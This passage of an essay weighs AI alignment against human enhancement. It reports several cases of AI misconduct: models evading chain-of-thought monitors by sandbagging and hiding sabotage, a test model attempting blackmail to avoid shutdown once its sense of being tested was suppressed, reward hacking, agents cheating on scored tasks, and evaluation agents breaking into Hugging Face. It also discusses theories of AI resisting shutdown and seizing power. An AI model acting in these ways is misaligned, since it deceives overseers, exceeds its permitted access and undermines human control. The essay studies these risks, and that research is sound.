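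This is a large advantage, but people can know how a network learns without knowing what it has learned. In the discussion of his 2023 post, Soares acknowledged some progress on finding out what networks have learned. For example, the researcher Neel Nanda had worked out how a small network did modular arithmetic, the kind in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. But programmers already knew how to do modular arithmetic, and Soares pointed out that nobody had learned from a network how to hand-write a program for something only networks could do.

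### Reading thoughts

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it or have another program read it. Millidge expects that researchers could still decode an AI's reasoning if it used internal numbers instead of words, perhaps by feeding the numbers to a copy of the AI and asking what they meant. The original AI might never detect the inspection.

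Brain scans reveal much less about a person than researchers can learn by inspecting a trained network. In 2023, neuroscientists at the University of Texas at Austin used scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were listening to. Each volunteer first had to spend about 16 hours in a scanner, and could defeat the method by silently counting or naming animals. Someone plotting to seize power would know she was being scanned and could use the same tactics.

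Written reasoning has since become less reliable as a way to monitor AI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and stressed that most of these results came from tests in which the model had instructions to evade monitoring.

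Astra also seemed better behaved than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flagging system relied partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the apparent improvement could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

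AI reasoning could become harder to monitor. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and lets the model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning at all. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" safeguard. How well people can monitor an AI by reading its reasoning therefore depends on how it is designed, and companies have commercial reasons to choose designs that make monitoring harder.

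Researchers have made more progress in reading the parts of a model's processing that don't appear in its output. At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied models made by the AI company Anthropic. They used 1,000 sample texts to measure how a small change in those numbers affects, on average, the chance that the model will produce each word then or later. This let them translate the state at any moment into a ranked list of words the model was disposed to use.

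When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high among the model's internal patterns just before it gave that answer. They then replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model answered "rugby". This showed that the pattern was a cause of the answer and not just a sign of it. Nobody can run the same test on a person by replacing one thought with another.

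Gurnee and colleagues also examined a test in which an AI assistant reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, its lists included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. In most of the other runs it still refused, giving ethical reasons. Some of its good behaviour had therefore depended on treating the situation as a test, which nobody could have learned from the first 180 runs alone.

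The patterns this method detects account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, and the method works best for ideas that a single word can express. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through these patterns, since a well-practised bad habit might bypass them. A list without alarming words is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Even so, developers can see a network's reasoning much better than anyone can see a person's.

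### Controlling experience

Developers choose what a network learns from, and they increasingly write the material themselves. They can also keep it in a simulated world for as long as they like. Parents and teachers have much less control, because children make friends and find their own books. Millidge adds that people often learn the opposite of what authorities teach them, because they recognise propaganda. He thinks a network that is only learning to imitate its data cannot do this, but one that learns from rewards might.

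However, developers who control the training material don't necessarily control what a network learns from it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on invented documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarded for completing such tasks. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Later safety training improved its behaviour in conversations but not in longer programming jobs. When the model received ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its lists. These words had begun to appear once the model was trained on the documents, before it received any reward for cheating.

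Developers still have a moderate advantage here, because they can remove the suspect documents and train the network again. Parents who regret sending their son to a particular school can't raise him a second time to see whether the school was to blame.

### Going back and trying again

Developers save copies of a network during training, so they can return it to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a brain. If something goes wrong, they can continue differently from an earlier copy, or train two copies in different ways and compare them.

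jdp described a case that shows how useful this is, and where it stops being useful. jdp had trained a language model by having a second model judge its writing with a yes or no. The judge was more likely to answer yes if the writing itself contained the word "yes". The trained model gradually became more agreeable, then put "yes" in every sentence, and finally wrote nothing else. Stopping the training early would have left a milder form of the same fault. Averaging the trained network with the original removed more of the damage than of the useful training. But jdp thought this remedy would be unacceptable for a superintelligence, because developers would have to create a misaligned one before they could repair it.

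A human generation takes about twenty years, while training a network takes minutes to months. In twenty years, one machine could complete about 350,000 half-hour training runs in succession. jdp compared AI research to the work of the Wright brothers, who found that the published data on wings were unreliable and tested more than 200 shapes in a wind tunnel. People can make progress this way without a complete theory, but only if they can run many tests and survive the failures.

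An enhancement programme would get very few tests. Millidge estimates that large-scale embryo selection and editing are 15 to 30 years away. The first children would then need about 20 years to grow up and more time to solve anything, so he expects the whole process to take at least 40 to 50 years. One benefit of the delay is that people would have 10 to 20 years to watch the first cohort grow up before its members held any power.

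Human rights would also limit what a programme could do about a failure. Millidge asks what would happen if 10% of a cohort turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Executing them, imprisoning them for life or trying to brainwash them would all be appalling. Most people don't object to deleting or retraining a network, though Millidge allows that they may be wrong. AI developers can therefore try again much more easily than such a programme could, but only if they discover a bad network while they can still shut it down.

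### Changing a mind directly

Doctors can alter what a person wants, but only crudely. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease mimic dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients with the disease by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 17% of those taking these drugs had problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sex, compared with 7% of the others.

Developers can suppress a particular pattern in a network, as in the blackmail test, or train the whole network against a behaviour they dislike. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a less direct method on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In thousands of tasks, they interrupted the model partway through, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the task. They did not train its behaviour in the tasks themselves. They then tested it without asking it to reflect and scored its answers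 from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (openly dishonest).

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with patterns for ethical words suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on work that included a faked discovery | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with secret orders to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, suppressing the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honest" removed most of the improvement, so the researchers could identify much of what their training had changed. In the second, a good part of the improvement remained, so some of it came from changes they had not identified.

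AI agents can now do some of this corrective work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small, freely available models. The faults included deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken opinions. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it and received a score. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

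For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's result on the hidden test. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also did better than the best proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, who covered seven of the faults and spent up to eight hours on each proposal. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck.

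In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found about 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues found that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts, but warned that the agents had not been trying hard to avoid detection. They also studied only faults that existing tests can measure, and did not check whether the corrections would survive extensive further training.

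Nobody can correct a person's character in 60 hours, so AI developers have a very strong advantage in correcting faults they know how to measure. Better neuroscience might narrow the gap. But Millidge points out that people who understood brains well enough to edit them precisely could probably also emulate them, or write AI programs that use the brain's methods. They might then have little reason to wait for enhanced children to grow up.

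### One network and many people

Developers who align one network can copy it exactly, but an enhancement programme would have to succeed separately with every person. Even clones would differ, since genes account for only about half of the differences in personality.

This is the weakest of the six advantages, because copying a network also copies any fault that its developers missed. A thousand enhanced people might include three who are dangerously callous and 997 who could oppose them. If a network is dangerous, so are all thousand copies of it, and none is likely to report the others. Companies also replace their models often, so they have to find and correct the faults again in each new one.

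### Whether access gives understanding

Millidge concludes that if we can't align systems that we can stop, copy, edit and experiment on, we have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. That would follow if control were all that mattered. MIRI replies that a modestly enhanced person would need much less correction because she would already have ordinary human emotions.

People can also have complete access to something without understanding it. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons, but nobody can still fully predict the worm's behaviour from it. Developers can read every number in a network with billions of connections, but they may understand what those numbers do even less than biologists understand the worm's neurons.

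A commenter under Soares's post replied that it may be possible to make a network behave well by knowing which designs and training produce good overall behaviour, without understanding the network well enough to rewrite it as an efficient program. Dog breeders, for example, produced gentle dogs long before anyone knew about genes. But breeders could see whether a dog was gentle, and dogs had no reason to fake gentleness while they waited to become strong enough to overpower their breeders.

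Without understanding, developers may not notice that their checks have failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI agents doing alignment research did not try to sabotage it. Important parts of the research have no clear test of success, so the agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors would spot. The developers would then release a misaligned system, confident that it was safe. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied avoided this problem because they worked only on faults with ready-made tests.

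People, by contrast, understand a good deal about one another without instruments. *Why would making humans smarter help?* describes a "comprehensibility gap" between humans and AI that would probably not exist between us and modestly smarter humans. Someone who has felt envy can often recognise it in a colleague and can guess what might make it worse.

Familiarity helps much less when someone tries to deceive. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people could tell lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of those people were judging strangers, and years of working together should help. But a much smarter person would probably lie better, and in extreme cases might have motives her colleagues had never felt.

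Anyone can read the lists of words that Gurnee and colleagues produced, which makes a network slightly more familiar. But finding "honest" on a list shows only that the model is disposed to use the word. Soares would still want to know whether the model cares about honesty.

### Better tools and a worse start

Even if developers had far better tools for correcting an AI than anyone has for correcting a person, the person could still be safer because she starts with better values. The earlier example, which used invented numbers and left out inspection, gave a carefully chosen volunteer a 0.9 chance of starting with good values and an AI a 0.1 chance.

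Suppose developers inspect each network, discard any that fails and start again until one passes. Suppose also that the inspection never rejects a good network. If *a* is the chance that an attempt produces good values and *m* is the chance that the inspection misses a bad network, then a network that passes has an *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*) chance of being good. The same formula applies to choosing people.

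| Chance of good values at the start (*a*) | Inspection misses half of bad cases | Misses 1 in 10 | Misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

If interviews miss half of the bad volunteers, a volunteer who passes has a 95% chance of being good. An AI with a 10% chance of being good before inspection has only a 53% chance after passing, even if the inspection misses only one bad network in ten. To match the volunteer, the inspection could miss no more than about one in 160. But if the AI started at 50% and the inspection missed one in 100, an AI that passed would have a 99% chance of being good, which would make it a safer choice than the volunteer.

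More attempts do not improve these figures, because they increase the chances of producing both a good network and a bad one that passes. Retraining a network until it passes can be worse than starting again, because the training may teach it to satisfy the inspection without improving its values. Millidge acknowledges that a network that finally passes has either lost the fault or fooled the detector.

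Researchers can estimate *m* by training faults into networks and asking inspectors who don't know about the faults to find them. Gurnee and colleagues tried their method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the method's lists for this model even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in the lists for a comparison model. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew what to look for, and accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

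The chance that a model starts with good values is harder to estimate, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers could look for differences like the one between 0 and 13 blackmail attempts in 180 runs, across many situations and after different kinds of training. If these differences became rare in more capable models, that would be evidence that those models started with better values. It would be bad news if the differences became more common, or if inspections missed more planted faults in more capable models, as happened with written reasoning in Astra.

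An enhancement programme would need the same two estimates for people, and both could get worse as the enhancements became more extreme. AI developers can take new measurements with every model they train, while a programme that worked on embryos would have to wait about twenty years to see how each cohort behaved as adults.

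## Whether an AI would be safer with human drives or without them

People evolved to want status, but developers don't have to give an AI that drive. Some researchers conclude that a machine without animal drives would not want to dominate us, however intelligent it became. Steven Byrnes instead expects such a machine to be ruthless, and proposes giving AI some of the social drives that make most people decent.

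### The case for leaving drives out

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. We associate the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win rank and leave offspring. But intelligence is only the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and it doesn't create a wish to dominate. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals a survival instinct. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so Zador and LeCun expect them to lack this instinct and serve whatever goals we set.

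Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. They infer that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

According to *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about natural selection and AI, intelligent aliens might threaten us, but a machine we built would not. The aliens would have evolved, so they might share our selfishness and hunger for power. An enhanced human would be more like the aliens, since she would still have the drives evolution gave her.

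*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), an article on a French technology site, reports that LeCun still sees domination as a biological trait and expects AI systems to pursue precise goals within built-in guardrails. According to TechRadar's *4 reasons why this AI Godfather thinks we shouldn't be afraid*, he said in 2023 that engineers would make these guardrails part of the machine's objective, so that it could not breach them.

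This argument answers part of jdp's worry. A machine that didn't care about rank would have no reason to cheat a rival out of the credit for a discovery, as Newton did, but it could still want power for other reasons.

### Power as a means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out a version of it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in the paper that defended the orthogonality thesis. A machine could use money and computing power whether its goal was to cure cancer or count grains of sand, and it could not pursue either goal if someone switched it off. It might therefore seek power and resist shutdown even if it had no desire for status or fear of death.

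Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to LeCun and Zador in a public Facebook exchange soon after their essay appeared. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. The robot's best plan is to press the button, even though nobody has given it hatred or a survival instinct.

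A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, let *p* be the chance that the human switches it off first, and let *c* be the value it would lose by pressing the button. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 − *c* if it presses, so it presses whenever *p* is greater than *c*. In Russell's example *c* is zero, so any risk of being switched off is enough to make the robot press the button.

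Zador replied that attacking people is usually risky, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, so *c* is usually large. LeCun replied that only very foolish engineers would leave out a penalty for harming people. With a penalty of *k*, the robot presses only when *p* is greater than *c* + *k*.

Both replies work for a weak robot. But a more capable one could avoid retaliation, which lowers *c*. It might also find harmful plans that no engineer had thought to penalise, for which *k* is zero. Russell pointed out that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had chosen what to show people by predicting what they would click on, and later had to change its objective from clicks. LeCun found this reassuring because the company had noticed the problem and corrected it. However, Facebook's software could not foresee the correction or prevent it.

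LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. Orangutans show that a fairly intelligent mind need not seek power, but they are weaker evidence about a mind that could plan years ahead and discover how useful power would be.

Another objection is that the thesis treats AI too much like an evolved organism. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they don't have to develop ambitions of their own. A robot with the goal "fetch coffee unless somebody tells you to stop" would have no reason to disable the person telling it to stop. If engineers could reliably install goals like that in a very capable machine, they would have solved much of the alignment problem. But Russell's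 example requires only a machine that chooses whatever best achieves its goal, whether or not it resembles an organism.

People often describe instrumental behaviour as if it were an animal drive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a test in which a chatbot was instructed to advance renewable energy at all costs. The chatbot then received an email explaining that the company no longer cared about that goal and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded from the test that such systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine questioned him, he gave a different reason, that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will see that it needs to survive. This second claim doesn't require a survival instinct, and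 it fits the test better, because the testers had supplied both a goal that justified survival and a way to survive.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They may have been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, which would have helped them do well.

If the agents broke into another company's systems to learn how a test worked, their reason had nothing to do with rank, and this one case shows that AI can take access nobody gave it without an evolved drive to dominate. It doesn't show how often this would happen, or that the agents would have wanted to keep power once they had it. Learning how a test works is also a much smaller aim than ruling people, and the agents may have had a different motive.

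LeCun blames the people in charge. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he said the agents did what they were designed to do and the problem was a poorly isolated environment. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack. But his case for safety assumes that engineers will remember the necessary safeguards and make them work, and here a leading company failed.

The incident isn't a clean test of a machine without human drives either, because language models learn from what humans have written.

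### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that a machine will have no human social drives unless programmers put them in, at least if it learns mainly from rewards and not by imitating people. But he thinks this is a reason to worry. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that we overlook how much of our decency depends on Approval Reward, the innate pleasure he thinks we take in being well regarded by others.

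For example, an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor takes a chemistry class long before she could earn anything from medicine. Byrnes thinks she keeps going mainly because she is already proud of her plan. People are so used to this that they become suspicious when someone pursues a distant goal through steps that nobody admires. When a person takes a highly paid job to give the money away, acquaintances often assume he really wants the salary. Most of us therefore keep to plans that people we respect would approve of.

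An AI without Approval Reward would choose plans for their results, and Byrnes expects it to treat people as complicated mechanisms to use or manipulate, like car engines. It would also resist correction. An AI with the goal of curing cancer, for example, would have a reason to keep that goal, whereas people often welcome a change in their desires if their friends would admire it.

Rewarding good behaviour from outside would not be enough. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed a robot following the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want her to notice it following the rules. It would then have no reason to follow them when she wasn't looking. Approval Reward responds to people's own thoughts, so they can be ashamed of a plan that nobody else knows about.

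Byrnes's theory of Approval Reward is unproven, but his objection to Zador and LeCun doesn't depend on every detail of it. A machine without animal drives would lack compassion and shame as well as vanity, so its designers would have to find another way to restrain it.

### Building social drives into a machine

Byrnes described the current version of his alternative in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026). He imagines that someone has worked out how the brain's cortex produces intelligence and has built an AI that learns the same way. The AI is already powerful and callous, and attempts to pause AI or enhance humans have failed. Its programmers ask him what to put in the reward function, which determines what the AI finds rewarding and which he compares to a person's innate drives.

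Programmers could instead choose a goal, such as designing a better solar cell without side effects, and try to make the AI pursue it. Their confidence would then come from knowing its goal. On Byrnes's approach, they would choose the AI's drives and let it develop its own goals from experience, as a child does. They wouldn't know those goals exactly, so their confidence would have to come from understanding what such drives usually lead to. He finds this approach more promising because it sometimes works in humans. He doesn't think a good upbringing could replace the drives, since people have raised chimpanzees in loving families and some have later mauled them.

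The programmers would first have to give the AI's reward function access to the AI's concepts of human feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch a lot of video, so that it forms concepts of emotions as it learns to predict what people do. The programmers would then search its network for these concepts and label them.

Next, the AI would have to use the concepts when it dealt with people. Software that detects faces and speech could direct the AI's attention to people, and the programmers could make that attention rewarding in itself.

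Finally, the programmers would connect these thoughts to rewards, so that the AI would find it pleasant to think that someone was happy or that someone was pleased with it. It could learn the first from video, but would need live conversations to learn the second, because people in a recording can't react to it. The programmers could also choose whose approval the AI cared about, which parents of teenagers can't do.

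| Human drive | What Byrnes would do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | Include | The AI would want people to be happy |
| Approval Reward | Include | It would take pride in honesty and respect people's wishes |
| Dislike of confusion and delight in understanding | Include | It might become proud of finding and sharing the truth |
| Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward | Leave out if possible | It would otherwise enjoy its enemies' suffering and pick fights |
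| The drive to feel feared | Leave out | He sees no use for it in making AI safe |
| Love, lust, play and loneliness | Leave out | He sees no use for these either |

Byrnes would remove the two hostile rewards by having the AI regard everyone as a friend, though he would keep a little spite if the AI turned out to need it. He doesn't want the AI to seek status either, but that drive is harder to remove because, in his theory, it grows out of Approval Reward, which he does want.

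Byrnes's answer is to influence what the AI takes pride in. In his example, Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. He might do so because the people he admires like wine, or he might already love wine, come to admire people who know a lot about it, and feel proud to be like them. An AI that set out to please its supervisor, Hugh, would be like Bob in the first case. Byrnes expects it would learn to seem honest before learning to be honest, because seeming honest is enough to win Hugh's approval. It would have an ordinary status drive and might lie and cheat to satisfy it.

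He would therefore rather start with a love of understanding and let it develop into pride in being truthful. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", and admits that it resembles him. It would read everything available and advise people on how to protect the world from dangerous AI, but would leave the decisions to them. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though every other plan he can think of seems worse.

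Balancing the drives would also be difficult. Too much sympathy might lead the AI to force everyone into drugged bliss, while too little would have no effect. Byrnes thinks there must be settings in between that work, but nobody knows what they are. The AI's sympathy might also be misdirected, so that it cares as little about humans as we do about bacteria, or spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

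### Whether social drives would survive great power

For a long time, Byrnes kept changing his mind about whether Approval Reward works only among people of similar power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies with no imaginable chance of discovery. If it wanted our admiration, it could brainwash us into adoring it.

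Byrnes then noticed that he worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and that he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He decided that he most fears failing to be honest and correct. People can also care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. He concludes that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up the right way.

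This conclusion rests mostly on one man's account of his own mind, and he has never held that kind of power. The experiments on power are less encouraging, since Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty didn't protect leaders from the effect of gaining power. Byrnes hopes that engineers could adjust whatever makes people depend on occasional real disapproval, but they would have to find it first.

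He also admits that his AI would almost certainly fall outside the human range. It might have ten times as many artificial neurons as a brain could hold. It would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, and its makers might have copied only a fraction of the circuits behind human social behaviour. So even if everyone with these drives behaved well, we couldn't conclude that the AI would too.

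An extremely enhanced human would also be smarter than any human has been, but she could have had an ordinary childhood and the full set of human drives. If such people stayed kind, that would be better evidence about Byrnes's AI than about Russell's coffee robot. It would not show whether an AI would stay kind with a different upbringing and an incomplete copy of those drives. Competition could also remove the drives, because a company whose generous AI was losing business to a more selfish one could change the reward function.

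### How human-like safe motives need to be

Carlsmith doubts that an AI needs human-like motives to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's methods will produce AI with strange, inhuman drives and that this will end in catastrophe. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he replied to them, accepts that the drives may well be strange. He thinks strange drives would be disastrous in an AI that used all its power to pursue its own vision of the distant future, but he doesn't want anyone to build such an AI. He wants AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue options, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

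An AI could have quite alien reasons for rejecting these options, as long as it rejected every one it actually encountered. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition software, which can be fooled by doctored pictures that would never fool a person but is still reliable enough for many uses.

He has in mind a motive that concerns actions rather than their results. An AI that wanted to minimize lying might tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow, but an AI that simply refuses to lie would not, even if it expected to tell five lies later as a result.

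In Carlsmith's analysis, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how much it wants what power would bring, how satisfied it is with what it can get legitimately, how strongly it objects to rogue methods and how much it fears failing. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by taking over, so even a slight wish for more resources would be enough. Their superintelligence resembles Russell's robot, which loses nothing by pressing the button. Carlsmith replies that the AI systems we most need for alignment research will be less powerful than that, and that people can limit their opportunities to go rogue.

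The chance that an AI never goes rogue depends heavily on how many opportunities it gets. Suppose it rejects each rogue option with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. If it encounters ten, the chance that it rejects them all is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. If it encounters 1,000, the chance falls to about 37%. In practice the AI's failures might not be independent, since an AI that accepts a plan once would probably accept it again.

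Carlsmith worries that an AI which refuses to lie but badly wants some result may find a way to seize power without lying. He adds that, under the traditional argument for AI risk, the same is true of an AI with ideal human goals and human moral rules. If that argument is right, human-like drives would not be enough to make AI safe. They could even make an AI harder to correct, because people resist being killed or having their values changed by force. But human-like motives are easier for us to predict, and Carlsmith concedes that strange ones make it harder to know how an AI will act in new situations. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange minds smarter than ourselves to refuse power, and hopes that we would need to do so only briefly.

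### Comparing takeovers

If an AI seized power, its drives would help determine what happened next. In what he presents as a rough research note, Davidson compares an AI takeover with a takeover by a human who uses AI, and leans towards thinking that the human would be worse.

Davidson compares what shaped humans with what shapes AIs. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors when these helped them survive and reproduce, and people still often benefit from behaving badly. AI companies try to reward only helpful and honest behaviour, and they can watch a model far more closely than society watches a person. He says today's models are nicer and more patient than most people. But he grants that very capable models might learn to trick their trainers, because a company can reward only what looks good to it.

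He also recognises that neither the average human nor the average AI would take over. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but much less about how much future AIs' values will. An example with invented numbers shows why the variation matters. Suppose the average human scores 0 for moral values, with a standard deviation of 1, the average AI scores 1, with a standard deviation of 3, and anyone scoring below −2 seizes power. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the AIs that seize power score about −3.6 on average, which is worse than the −2.4 or so for the humans who do, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

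Davidson thinks this example would overstate the danger from AI, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for rules and other people's freedom than on how good their goals are. An AI might have learned good goals but no reluctance to impose them. A human who takes over is likely to be self-obsessed, and may want revenge or enjoy cruelty. Davidson considers these traits less likely in an AI. He grants that a ruler with everything he needs would have less reason to mistreat people. But the survey of attitudes to hell suggests that some people would want to anyway.

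His comparison bears on what would happen if the enhancement programme MIRI wants, which is meant to choose altruistic people, chose cruel ones instead. A cruel human ruler might be worse than a machine that had never learned to enjoy cruelty. The comparison doesn't establish whether an AI is more or less likely to take over than a human.

### Where language models fall

Today's language models fit neither design. Nobody writes Approval Reward into them, but they are first trained to imitate text from people who have it. Byrnes notes that they therefore show some of the behaviour it produces, such as considering what others would think. Optimists take this as a sign that alignment may be achievable, while pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down in more powerful models. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI. LeCun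 doesn't expect this either. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports him saying in Paris in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

Language models learn to imitate human text, which weakens the argument that AI will lack human vices because it never evolved. The people who wrote that text did evolve, and they wrote about ambition, revenge and the fear of death. A model could learn to act out any of these without having the innate drive behind it.

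Carlsmith finds some reassurance in the same text. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers start shaping its behaviour, so developers can build its motives around those concepts. He acknowledges that a model can understand honesty without caring about it.

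Later training may make models less human-like. Davidson expects future models to spend much more of their training on tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as writing software. This could reward drives such as making progress every minute, avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require, and disliking the sight of a clock that shows the work is late. It might also reward an interest in how tests are scored. None of these drives is cruel, but an AI that ruled the world to satisfy them might fill the future with things of no value to people.

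Developers could test this by saving copies of a model before and after such training and giving each copy chances to break rules unobserved. If the later copies broke rules more often, the habits learned from human text would be wearing off. Davidson suggests training a programming model in a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes be graded on honesty and kindness as well as code. That would bring its training somewhat closer to a human upbringing, but the model might still learn to behave well only when it expected to be graded.
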